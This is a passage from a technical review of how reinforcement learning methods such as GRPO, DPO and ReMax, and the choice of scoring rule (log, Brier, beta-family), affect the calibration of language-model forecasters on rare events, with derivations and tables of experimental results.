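DPO could directly reinforce only answers that the original model had produced. If that model never answered 0.1 percent, no training pair contained that forecast, though the trained model could still learn to give lower probabilities in general. DPO also changes how likely the model is to produce a whole answer, including the reasoning, so some of the change may have been in the model's reasoning rather than its final forecast.

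*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel et al.) later compared DPO with several reinforcement learning methods, each trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions. ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from the Brier reward, had the lowest average Brier score (0.199) and the lowest expected calibration error (0.067) on 1,265 later questions. This fits the argument that the size of errors matters for calibration. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the DPO model also made more passes through the questions, and it provides little evidence about events with a 1 percent chance.

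By August 2026, the same group, Turtel and colleagues, had settled on a simpler method for its comparison of scoring rules. They used the proper score as the reward and kept only GRPO's subtraction of the group average. They left out the penalty for moving away from the original model because it would make the model sacrifice forecast quality to stay close to the original.

Subtracting an average leaves the differences between rewards intact. Witkowski and colleagues' lottery relies on the same principle, which they took from an earlier rule that pays each forecaster their own score minus the average of the others' scores. Standard GRPO then divides by the spread of the rewards, which discards much of the information about how large those differences were.

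## Reinforcement learning that divides rewards by their spread

Dividing rewards by their spread can undo the benefit of a proper score. On a rare event, it has nearly the same effect as ranking forecasts by how close they came to the outcome.

### The advantage with and without the division

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces GRPO to DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning. Let r₁ to r_G be the rewards of the G rollouts on one question, m their average and s their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the average. The two versions of the advantage of rollout i are:

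With the division: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

Without the division: Aᵢ = rᵢ − m

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. Ye and colleagues set it to one millionth.

On math problems, the reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and dividing by the spread changes how much each question counts. According to the textbook, questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right count for more, because their rewards vary little. Correct answers are still favored over wrong ones, but *GradAlign* (2026) gives a counterexample showing that this depends on rewards having only two possible values. With other rewards, the division can change the average direction of training. In a group of two rollouts, it preserves which reward is higher but not by how much.

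Subtracting the average reward does not cause this distortion in forecasting, because a rollout's reward depends only on its own forecast and the outcome. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the subtraction distorts training when rewards depend on the other rollouts, for example through a bonus for diverse answers.

### Two rollouts on a 1 percent event

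Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of happening, and one rollout forecasts 1 percent while another forecasts 0.1 percent. With only two rewards, the standard deviation equals each reward's distance from their average. Dividing by it therefore gives the forecast with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however far apart the rewards are. The table shows the advantage of the 0.1 percent forecast, ignoring ε.

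| Method | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward, average subtracted | +0.00005 | −0.00895 | −0.00004 |
| Log reward, average subtracted | +0.0045 | −1.15 | −0.0070 |
| Either reward, also divided by the spread | +1 | −1 | +0.98 |

On average, both scores favor the correct forecast, but dividing rewards by their spread makes them favor the forecast that is ten times too low. Under the Brier score, the spread of rewards is 181 times larger after a yes than after a no. A single yes should outweigh a single no by that same factor, but the division removes that difference in weight.

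Sampling more rollouts does not solve the problem. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) analyzes groups in which each rollout chooses between a fixed payoff and a gamble, and all rollouts that gamble get the same result. In one example, the fixed payoff is 0.9, and the gamble has an 80 percent chance of paying 1 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble pays only 0.8 on average, but the normalized update favors it at every group size from 2 to 64. Gupta proves that this update depends on the chance that the gamble wins minus the chance that it loses, regardless of how much it wins or loses.

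Forecasting has the same structure because all rollouts on a question share one outcome. Subtracting the 1 percent forecast's reward from every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged and makes the 0.1 percent forecast equivalent to Gupta's gamble. If a group contains only these two forecasts, whatever its size, training therefore pushes the model toward 0.1 percent on average.

A larger ε would weaken the effect and, if large enough, reverse it. In the example with two rollouts and a Brier reward, the average advantage of the lower forecast is still +0.32 when ε is 0.0001, a value that Gupta also tested. It becomes negative only when ε exceeds about 0.011, more than ten thousand times the value that Ye and colleagues used.

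The division also changes the result for the four ceasefire forecasts of 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent, where the true probability was 5 percent:

| Stated probability | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.0056 | +0.71 |
| 5% | +0.0065 | +0.61 |
| 10% | +0.0040 | +0.20 |
| 20% | −0.0160 | −1.53 |

Without the division, the correct forecast has the largest average advantage. With it, the 2 percent forecast does.

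### Why the choice of proper score does not help

The following derivation applies to any smooth proper score when the forecasts in a group are close together. Let S₁(p) be the reward for a forecast of p when the answer is yes, and S₀(p) the reward when it is no. Suppose the forecast in rollout i is p + dᵢ, where dᵢ is small, and let zᵢ be the number of standard deviations that forecast is above the group's average.

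After a yes, the reward is approximately S₁(p) + S₁′(p)dᵢ, where S₁′(p) is the slope of the score. Subtracting the average removes S₁(p), and dividing by the spread removes the slope. Higher forecasts do better after a yes, so the advantage is +zᵢ. After a no, lower forecasts do better, and the same steps give −zᵢ. With a true probability of q, the average advantage is:

qzᵢ − (1 − q)zᵢ = (2q − 1)zᵢ

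For a 1 percent event this is −0.98zᵢ, so the update favors the lowest forecasts. The result no longer depends on the score or the current forecast p, so, as with ranking, the push does not weaken when the forecast reaches 1 percent. Forecasts drift to the lowest value allowed for any event less likely than 50 percent, and to the highest for any event more likely than that.

Without the division, the average advantage is:

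[qS₁′(p) + (1 − q)S₀′(p)](dᵢ − d̄)

Here d̄ is the average of the dᵢ. For the Brier reward, the bracketed expression equals 2(q − p). It is zero when the forecast is correct, negative when it is too high and positive when it is too low.

The derivation assumes that the forecasts are close together relative to p, so that the slope of the score hardly changes between them, and that ε is small compared with the spread of rewards. It also assumes that yeses occur at their true rate, which a small training set does not guarantee. The result covers only the part of the update that comes from the reward, and leaves out any penalty for moving away from the original model, limits on the size of each update, and the effects of training on other questions. If the model cannot distinguish between several kinds of event, q is their average rate.

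Dividing by the spread of the rewards can cause less bias when the forecasts in a group vary more. Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec, in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, calculated the advantages for an event with a true probability of 70 percent. When the model's forecasts were spread evenly from 1 to 99 percent, the division caused almost no bias. When the forecasts were concentrated around 70 percent, it made higher forecasts look better than they were. The bias was larger still when the model was already very overconfident. The bias therefore grows as the model becomes surer of its answer, so training pushes an overconfident model harder toward further overconfidence.

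### Experiments where the division was the main difference

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this in August 2025 on artificial data. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories and drew each category's true probability at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable weights that chose one of 99 forecasts, from 1 to 99 percent, for each category. The reward was the log score.

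Standard GRPO pushed the forecast to 1 percent for every category with a true probability below 50 percent and to 99 percent for every category above it. Expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without dividing rewards by their spread. The 0.239 is almost exactly what the derivation predicts. If true probabilities are spread evenly, the categories below 50 percent average 25 percent, so a forecast of 1 percent is on average 24 points too low. Above 50 percent, forecasts are too high by the same amount.

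They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a gene-editing experiment. Each question asked how likely it was that suppressing a named gene with CRISPR would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The test used genes that had not appeared in training. PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning algorithms, did not divide rewards by the group's spread.

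| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | ECE, CRISPR data | Accuracy, CRISPR data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the division | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here measures only whether a forecast was on the correct side of 50 percent, so it was nearly identical for all four, and a trainer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

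The CRISPR figure for standard GRPO comes from the end of training. The model's score on separate validation questions began to fall early, but the researchers continued training to see where its forecasts would settle. Stopping earlier would presumably have given a smaller error. The three other methods stayed well calibrated through all 16 passes over the data, so repetition alone does not explain the overconfidence.

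These experiments provide little evidence about events as rare as 1 percent. The models could not give a forecast below 1 percent, so a model whose forecasts fell to this floor would be exactly right about a 1 percent event. With a floor of 0.1 percent, the same behavior would understate the risk tenfold. On average, only about one of the 20 artificial categories would have a true probability below 5 percent. Strong effects are naturally rare in the gene-editing data, but Bereket and Leskovec balanced the questions so that half had a yes answer. The experiments show how the error arises and its direction, but its size below 1 percent has to be calculated mathematically.

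### The Polymarket experiment of May 2025

Turtel and colleagues had already encountered the problem in their May 2025 comparison of methods for training a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date.

The methods included GRPO with and without the division. Both versions used a Brier reward, the same learning rate, four rollouts per question and the same penalty for moving away from the original model, so comparing them isolates the effect of the division. All 1,265 test questions had prediction dates after the last training question resolved. The researchers also used OpenAI's o3 model to find and remove questions whose news articles contained later information.

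Without safeguards, the model trained with standard GRPO made 39.3 percent of its forecasts between 0 and 10 percent or between 90 and 100 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 100 percent. When training did not divide rewards by their spread, the share in those ranges was 7.9 percent.

The Brier scores suggest that 39.3 percent was too many extreme forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.09 in the outer tenths and at most 0.25 elsewhere. A calibrated forecaster with 39.3 percent of its forecasts in the outer tenths would therefore have an expected average of at most 0.187. Standard GRPO did worse than ReMax, which scored 0.199. Chance could put a score this far above 0.187, but that limit is generous because it assumes that every extreme forecast was exactly 10 or 90 percent and every other forecast was 50 percent.

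Removing the division caused some of the model's answers to switch between English and Chinese or break down into gibberish. The team then added safeguards, including penalties for such text and for missing explanations, and trained on about 100,000 questions, most of them generated automatically. After these changes, 13.1 percent of forecasts fell in the outer tenths, up from 7.9 percent. The increase could have come from the safeguards, the change in the number of questions, or both.

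| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division, about 100,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, about 100,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

### Was 7.9 percent too timid?

Prediction market prices are often near 0 or 100 percent because many questions are close to settled. A model that makes such forecasts only 7.9 percent of the time might have gone from overconfident to too cautious. But the right share of extreme forecasts depends on how much information the forecaster has, and the market prices reflected more information than the model had.

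For a rough calculation, suppose a calibrated forecaster's probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1, centered on 50 percent. An average Brier score of 0.20 then goes with about 6 percent of forecasts falling below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and a score of 0.15 with about 28 percent. A share of 7.9 percent would be about right for a model with a score near 0.20, but far too low for a forecaster as well informed as the market. Real questions are less symmetrical, so the calculation shows only that 7.9 percent is not obviously a sign of underconfidence.

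A betting simulation in the same paper also suggests that the model's forecasts added little to market prices near 0 or 100 percent. Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet on each test question whenever the model disagreed with the market. Bets based on the seven combined ReMax forecasts made nearly all their profit on questions priced between 40 and 60 percent. At the extremes, betting against the market did no better than chance.

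Forecasts of 0.1 percent and 9 percent count the same in both the 39.3 percent and the 7.9 percent figures, so neither figure shows how the models did on the rarest events.

### Questions with more than two possible answers

*AlphaBet*, the October 2026 paper by Ye and colleagues, extends the analysis to questions such as which of several candidates will win an election. Its second proposition has two parts. Subtracting the group's average reward shrinks the expected update by a factor of 1 − 1/G but leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by the spread makes the update aim at a different set of probabilities. In the limit of a very large group, the new target for answer k is:

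q̃(k) = [q(k)/(σ(k) + ε)] / Σⱼ[q(j)/(σ(j) + ε)]

Here q(k) is the true probability of answer k, and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the model's scores across rollouts if k turns out to be correct. Answer k gets less weight when σ(k) is larger. The target stays correct only if σ is the same for every answer.

The Brier scores of the four ceasefire forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.121 if the question resolves yes and 0.016 if it resolves no. If the model gives each forecast equally often, the formula turns the true probability of 5 percent into a target of about 0.7 percent.

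For yes-or-no questions with closely grouped forecasts, the formula has a simple form. The expected value of a proper score is flat at the true probability, which fixes the ratio of its two slopes. As a result, the spread after a yes is (1 − p)/p times the spread after a no, whichever smooth proper score the trainer uses. Ignoring ε, the target is then:

target odds = true odds × odds of the current forecast

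If the true probability is 1 percent and the model's forecast is also 1 percent, the true odds and the model's odds are both 1 to 99. The target odds are then 1 to 9,801, a probability of about 0.01 percent. As the model moves toward that target, its own odds fall, which lowers the target further. This feedback, which Bereket and Leskovec observed, explains why the model does not settle at a moderately low value.

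Ye and colleagues caution that the distortion does not always produce overconfidence. It makes the target more extreme when likelier answers have smaller spreads, but other patterns can flatten it. Suppose three candidates have true chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent, while the model gives the first about 30 percent and splits the rest evenly between the other two. If the rollouts differ only in how much they give the first candidate, their Brier scores vary more than twice as much when that candidate wins as when another does. The formula then gives a target of about 39, 46 and 15 percent, which is too low for the first candidate and too high for the least likely one.

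Something similar can happen on a yes-or-no question. If the model's forecasts for a 1 percent event cluster around 70 percent, the target is about 2.3 percent instead of 1 percent. From there, training still pushes the forecasts down, and the target falls as they do.

The proposition describes a single update for a model with fixed evidence. In the actual system, each rollout ran its own searches and could find different articles, so part of the spread in rewards came from differences in evidence. The target also changes as the model changes, so the formula alone is not enough to predict where training will end.

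### What happened when AlphaBet kept the division

Ye and colleagues tested the prediction with GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, using 16 rollouts per question. They trained it with and without the division, first under a Brier reward and then under a log reward, and changed nothing else within each pair. They evaluated 3,188 forecasts on 230 later events, which had about eight possible answers on average. The table gives the results after 39 training steps, slightly more than one pass through the training tasks. Brier scores are on the paper's doubled scale, and unusable answers receive the worst possible score.

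| Reward | Division by the spread | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Dividing by the spread made both scores worse under both rewards. Training with the log reward and the division left the model with a worse Brier score than the untrained model's 0.731, and slightly worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every possible answer the same probability.

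Under the Brier reward, part of the gap between the two runs comes from unusable answers, which were much more common in the run with the division. Removing these from each average reduces the gap from 0.090 to about 0.04. In the paper's own comparison, which used only forecasts for which both models gave a usable answer, dropping the division still had a statistically significant benefit. Under the log reward, unusable answers were rare in both runs and explain almost none of the difference.

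The share of questions on which the model's top choice was correct did not differ significantly in either pair (p = 0.099 and p = 0.114). To find out what had gone wrong, Ye and colleagues used the Murphy decomposition, which splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures the squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely from unlikely events, and uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Most of the deterioration was in reliability. The model still ranked likelier answers higher, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers came true.

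The paper's Appendix C.5 reports that models trained with the division put more probability on their top choice and less on the other answers. The division therefore made these models overconfident, although in theory it can also make forecasts flatter. This result is the best evidence that the problem affects large models on real forecasting questions.

The finding of general overconfidence makes errors on rare events likely but does not measure them, so it is weaker evidence about events with a 1 percent chance. For the decomposition, the team treated each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no forecast and sorted the forecasts into ten equally wide bins. The lowest bin runs from 0 to 10 percent, so if a model gave some events a 0.1 percent chance and others 5 percent, its errors could go in opposite directions and cancel out.

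### Better calibration from an algorithm described only as GRPO

One experiment seems to point the other way. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on new questions every day, using web searches, a Brier reward and four rollouts per question. They updated the models once the answers were known. Expected calibration error fell gradually over eight days of training. The paper calls the algorithm GRPO but does not specify whether it divided rewards by their spread.

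Even if it did, the result would be consistent with the mathematics. An underconfident model improves at first under either version, because both push its forecasts for unlikely events down. Han and colleagues aimed for 500 questions a day, but about a third had no retrievable answer by the deadline, so eight days would provide roughly 2,600 questions. Training may have ended before the forecasts fell too low.

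### Why some trainers keep the division

Outside forecasting, the division can make training faster and more stable. *Learning to Correct* (2026) found that three related methods learned a maze task from fewer examples when they used the division. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Removing the division hardly changed the model's accuracy, but none of its answers had the correct format, compared with 76 percent under standard GRPO.

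This could be a serious problem for forecasting models, which also have to learn a format, but Ye and colleagues avoided it. Their reward penalized badly formatted answers, and the two runs without the division produced only 3 and 13 unusable answers out of 3,188. The gibberish that Turtel and colleagues reported became less common after they added safeguards. These problems seem manageable, whereas the overconfidence caused by the division gets worse with more training.

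The division does harm because the divisor after a yes differs from the divisor after a no. A trainer can make updates larger or smaller without changing the balance between the two outcomes by multiplying every advantage by the same constant. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence in their answers, also omits the division. It cites Bereket and Leskovec and warns that the division can amplify small differences in a Brier reward.

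### The weak signal that remains

Removing the division makes the average push correct again, but that push is weak for rare events. In the example with forecasts of 0.1 and 1 percent, the lower forecast's average advantage under the Brier reward is −0.00004. The advantage from a single question typically differs from that average by about 0.0009, depending on whether the event happens. A trainer would need about 490 independent questions on 1 percent events before the accumulated push toward the correct forecast was as large as the typical random variation in the total. Under the log reward, the trainer would need about 270.

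Dividing rewards by their spread makes the push toward the wrong forecast about five times as large as the random variation after a single question. A model trained with standard GRPO therefore quickly becomes overconfident on rare events. With the corrected version, the model learns calibration slowly, at a rate that depends partly on the scoring rule.

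## Choosing the scoring rule: five rewards compared

All strictly proper scores have the same best forecast, so the choice between them matters only because training never quite reaches that forecast. To find out how much it matters, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 questions and changed only the reward. They used the log, Brier and spherical scores, and two scores from the beta family, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). They did not divide rewards by their spread, so the differences between the scores still affected the updates.

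### Where each score puts its weight

Suppose someone will buy insurance if the forecast risk is above a threshold c, such as 0.5 percent. Buying it needlessly costs c and failing to buy it when it was needed costs 1 − c, so buying is worthwhile exactly when the true probability is above c. A forecast of 0.1 percent for a 1 percent risk harms only people whose thresholds lie between 0.1 and 1 percent, because everyone else makes the same decision under either number.

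Every proper score for yes-or-no questions is a weighted total of such costs over all thresholds. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use this older result to build scores for AI agents that update their chance of success as they work. The weight function w(c) gives the weight on each threshold. If the true probability is q and the forecast p is too low, the regret is:

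Regret = ∫ (q − c) w(c) dc, with c running from p to q

The Brier score has the same weight everywhere, and the log score has w(c) = 1/[c(1 − c)], which grows without limit towards 0 and 1. The beta family covers both and much else:

w(c) ∝ c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1)

Beta(1,1) is the Brier score multiplied by a constant, and the log score is the limit as α and β fall to zero. Multiplying a score by a constant does not change the best forecast and acts much like a change in the learning rate. The table therefore scales each score to a total weight of 1, except the log score, whose total weight is infinite. The last column gives the share of the total weight on thresholds between 0.1 and 1 percent. For the log score, this is the share of the weight between 0.1 and 99.9 percent.

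| Score | Weight at 1% | Weight at 12.5% | Weight at 50% | Share between 0.1% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 101 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 17% |
| Brier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.9% |
| Spherical | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 0.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.67 | 3.53 | 0.28 | 0.3% |
| Beta(8,8) | almost 0 | 0.01 | 3.14 | almost 0 |

Turtel and colleagues included Beta(2,8) because it puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, but this holds only for moderately low ones. Its weight peaks at 12.5 percent and exceeds the Brier score's between about 1.5 and 38 percent, but falls towards zero below that range. On the table's scale, the penalty for forecasting 0.1 percent for a 1 percent event is 0.000041 under the Brier score and only 0.000011 under Beta(2,8). Beta(2,8) would therefore protect less than the Brier score against overconfidence on events this rare.

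The gap widens as events become rarer. When the true probability q is small, the regret from understating it tenfold is proportional to q under the log score, q² under the Brier score and q³ under Beta(2,8). If q is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, that regret is 10 times smaller under the log score, 100 times smaller under the Brier score and about 1,000 times smaller under Beta(2,8).

A beta score emphasizes rare events only if α is below 1. Beta(0.5,0.5) would put 4.4 percent of its weight between 0.1 and 1 percent, about five times the Brier score's share, and its maximum loss would still be finite. The experiment did not include a score of this kind. If α or β is zero, the loss has no upper limit, and with negative values it grows even faster. *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score by Tailored Loss Functions* (2016) describes the scores with both parameters between −1 and 0 as highly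 sensitive to small differences between small probabilities, and cites an argument that the more extreme ones are unsuitable for forecasting.

### How the five models did

Turtel and colleagues sampled five forecasts for each of the 965 test questions, which gave 4,825 forecasts per model. AUC-ROC in the next table is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. It measures ranking but not calibration. Answer length is in tokens, which are words or word fragments.

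| Reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | ECE (lower is better) | AUC-ROC (higher is better) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
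| None (original model) | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

Training helped under every reward. The Brier reward lowered the average Brier score by 0.0213 (95% confidence interval 0.0118 to 0.0314). The log, spherical and Beta(2,8) rewards did nearly as well, and these four models differ much less from each other than from the original model.

Beta(8,8) did worst. Its calibration error and log score hardly improved. This fits its weight function, which is concentrated around 50 percent and gives almost no weight to forecasts below 10 percent. Only 28.5 percent of questions in the test set resolved yes, so many good forecasts are low, and this reward depended little on how accurate those forecasts were. However, this was a single run, and the model also wrote far longer answers than the others did.

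The calibration curves plot how often events happened against the forecast probability. They reflect the trained models' generally better calibration and more frequent low forecasts. If the curves use ten bins, as the calibration error does, the lowest bin is too wide to show errors on events with a 1 percent chance. The paper has no separate results for rare events.

The log scores provide a little indirect evidence about overconfidence on rare events, because they heavily penalize very low forecasts for events that then happen. But the repeated runs show that a few questions can determine the result of the comparison.

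### How much of the difference is luck

Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. Changing the seed changes the random parts of training but not the method.

| Reward and run | Brier score | ECE | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, run 1 | 0.1638 | 0.0336 | −0.5096 |
| Log, run 2 | 0.1644 | 0.0312 | −0.5099 |
| Log, run 3 | 0.1670 | 0.0632 | −0.5184 |
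| Log, average | 0.1651 | 0.0426 | −0.5126 |
| Brier, run 1 | 0.1682 | 0.0732 | −0.5263 |
| Brier, run 2 | 0.1669 | 0.0589 | −0.5268 |
| Brier, run 3 | 0.1635 | 0.0645 | −0.5195 |
| Brier, average | 0.1662 | 0.0655 | −0.5242 |

The log-trained models had a slightly better Brier score on average, reversing the Brier reward's earlier small lead. Average AUC-ROC was identical at 0.7395. The log reward kept its lead in calibration, although its worst run had a higher calibration error than the best Brier run.

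All three log runs had better log scores than all three Brier runs. If the two rewards were equivalent, this result would happen by chance one time in 20, so it is suggestive but not strong evidence.

The average gap in log score is 0.0116, which comes to 56 points over 4,825 forecasts. Suppose that on some question the Brier-trained model forecast 0.1 percent all five times, the log-trained model forecast 5 percent, and the event happened. That question alone would account for about 20 points. Three like it would explain the whole gap, but so would many slightly better forecasts by the log-trained model. We would need scores for individual forecasts to tell whether the log reward made the model more careful about unlikely events, and the paper does not report them.

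The calibration errors need similar caution because observed frequencies vary by chance. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.02 to 0.03 on 965 questions. Two of the log runs came close to that, so on average over all their forecasts, they were about as well calibrated as this test could show.

The other three rewards had only one run each, and their ranking depends on how many forecasts per question are used. The model trained on Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score, log score and ECE of all five models with a single forecast per question, but the Brier-trained model had the best Brier and log scores with the median of five. Training on a score did not reliably produce the best model by that score. In the main comparison, the Brier-trained model beat the spherical-trained one on the spherical score, and the model trained on Beta(8,8) came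 last of the five on Beta(8,8).

The results favor the log reward over the Brier reward if the aim is overall calibration, and they give a reason to avoid Beta(8,8). They don't show how the other rewards rank.

### Bias, information and noise

Models with nearly the same Brier score can make different kinds of errors. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model that divides forecasting errors into bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks outcomes, and noise is the rest. The next table shows how much the change in each component contributed to the improvement over the original model, as a percentage of the original model's Brier score. A negative number means the component got worse.

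| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Reduced bias was the largest gain under every reward, though only narrowly under Beta(8,8). The trained models gave many more low probabilities, so the original model had probably overestimated how often events happen. Lowering forecasts in general would correct most of that bias, but it could make them too low for events with a 1 percent chance. The analysis estimates a single bias for all questions, so errors on common events can hide opposite errors on rare ones.

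The log reward reduced noise the most, while the Brier reward added more information. The repeated runs showed the same contrast, with an estimated probability above 99.9 percent that the Brier-trained models had both more information and more noise than the log-trained ones. This estimate assumes that the statistical model is right, and it applies to one language model and one set of questions.

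The scoring rule may, however, have acted only indirectly, through the length of the answers. The two models with the longest answers, trained on the Brier score and Beta(8,8), also had the largest gains in information. Longer reasoning could plausibly extract more from the news articles, and the experiment fixed the number of training steps but not the length of the answers. It remains unclear why training on one score led to answers six or seven times as long as training on another.

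Turtel and colleagues suggest that the difference could guide the choice of reward. The Brier-trained model might suit a system that averages many forecasts, because averaging partly cancels the noise. A user who acts on single forecasts would have more reason to want the steadier log-trained model. For rare events, acting on single forecasts is more worrying than averaging, because the user may see only one forecast that happens to come out at 0.1 percent.

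### Two ways to limit the log score, only one of them safe

Trainers who use the log score need to prevent infinite losses. The two simple ways to do this look almost the same in code but create different incentives.

Turtel and colleagues clip the forecast itself before scoring. Any probability below 0.001 counts as 0.001, and any above 0.999 counts as 0.999, whether or not the event happens. The worst score for a valid forecast is therefore about −6.9, and an answer with no readable forecast gets −8 so that it always does worse. The true probability is still the best forecast when it is above the 0.001 floor, but all forecasts below the floor earn the same score, so the model gains nothing by going lower and isn't corrected if it does. They note that the floor penalizes overconfidence at the low end less than the full log score would.

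The other method does not change the forecast but limits the loss by setting a minimum score for when the event happens. If the event does not happen, a lower forecast still gets a higher score, down to a forecast of zero.

A limit of −5 corresponds to a floor of e⁻⁵, or 0.67 percent. The table gives the expected score with this limit for an event with a true probability of 1 percent.

| Forecast | Full log score | Forecast clipped at 0.67% | Loss limited to −5 |
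|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | −0.0567 | −0.0500 |
| 0.1% | −0.0701 | −0.0567 | −0.0510 |
| 1% | −0.0560 | −0.0560 | −0.0560 |
| 2% | −0.0591 | −0.0591 | −0.0591 |

With the full score or the clipped forecast, 1 percent is the best answer. With the limited loss, 0.1 percent scores better than 1 percent, and zero scores better still. Limiting the loss makes the score improper, so it favors overconfidence on average, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

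The size of the affected range follows from comparing a forecast of zero with the truth. Let f be the floor, so that the largest loss is ln f:

Expected score for forecasting zero = q ln f

Expected score for forecasting q = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

A forecast of zero has a better expected score than the true probability q when q ln(q/f) is less than −(1 − q) ln(1 − q). For small q the right-hand side is close to q, so the condition becomes ln(q/f) < 1, or q < 2.7f. With a limit of −5, this holds for every event with a probability below about 1.8 percent. Likewise, the model does best by forecasting certainty for events above about 98.2 percent.

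Ye and colleagues used the second method in their runs with a log reward, setting a floor of 0.1 percent on the probability of the answer that came true. They prove in an appendix that this makes the score improper, using an event rarer than the floor as their counterexample. On a yes-or-no question, the problem extends slightly above the floor, to events with a chance of up to about 0.27 percent. The event in the standard example has a 1 percent chance, so their reward still favored the correct answer there. Some of their questions had more than two possible answers, though, and the least likely of these may have had chances below 0.27 percent. Their main results came from the Brier reward, which needs no floor.

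A trainer can therefore keep the log score finite without harming its incentives, by clipping the forecast for both outcomes and setting the floor well below the probabilities of the rarest events that matter. With a floor at 0.1 percent, the model can still learn to distinguish 0.1 from 1 percent, but not 0.01 from 0.1 percent.

### Stable updates or a strong signal from rare events

The Brier score remains popular, and Mantic is among the trainers who prefer it. The usual worry about the log score is that rare surprises produce very large updates.

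Suppose two questions, each with two rollouts, both resolve yes. The forecasts are 20 and 40 percent on the first question, and 0.1 and 1 percent on the second. On the first, the advantages are plus and minus 0.14 under the Brier reward and plus and minus 0.35 under the log reward. On the second, they are plus and minus 0.009 under Brier and plus and minus 1.15 under log. The second outcome, which is more surprising, therefore counts about a sixteenth as much as the first under the Brier reward, and more than three times as much under the log reward. The Brier reward gives almost no weight to the only kind of event that can teach a model not to forecast 0.1 percent. Under the log reward, one such event can dominate a training step, but so can one mislabeled question or one answer the model produced by accident.

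*Beyond Prediction* (2026) reports this problem in training agents that choose actions based on images and text. It tested a reward based on the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the correct action, relative to random guessing among four actions. A confident correct choice scored 1.38, while a confident mistake could score −5.62 or lower. Training became unstable, and the researchers could not find one setting that worked for both successes and failures. However, the log term was added to a reward for completing the task, and part of the difficulty was keeping it from outweighing that main reward. That part does not arise when a forecasting model is trained on the log score alone.

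The forecasting experiment shows no such instability. The log-trained model produced no unreadable answers in testing and had the least noise of the five models. The floor of 0.1 percent probably helped, since it kept any single loss below 7. Turtel and colleagues used the same learning rate for all five rewards, so either score might do better with its own settings.

For rare events, the log score with a clipped forecast looks like the better choice in theory, and the evidence from training mildly supports it.

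### When the model also chooses the answer

Much of the research on rewards and calibration is about a related task, in which the model answers a question, such as a math problem, and says how confident it is that the answer is right. The standard reward for this task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence.

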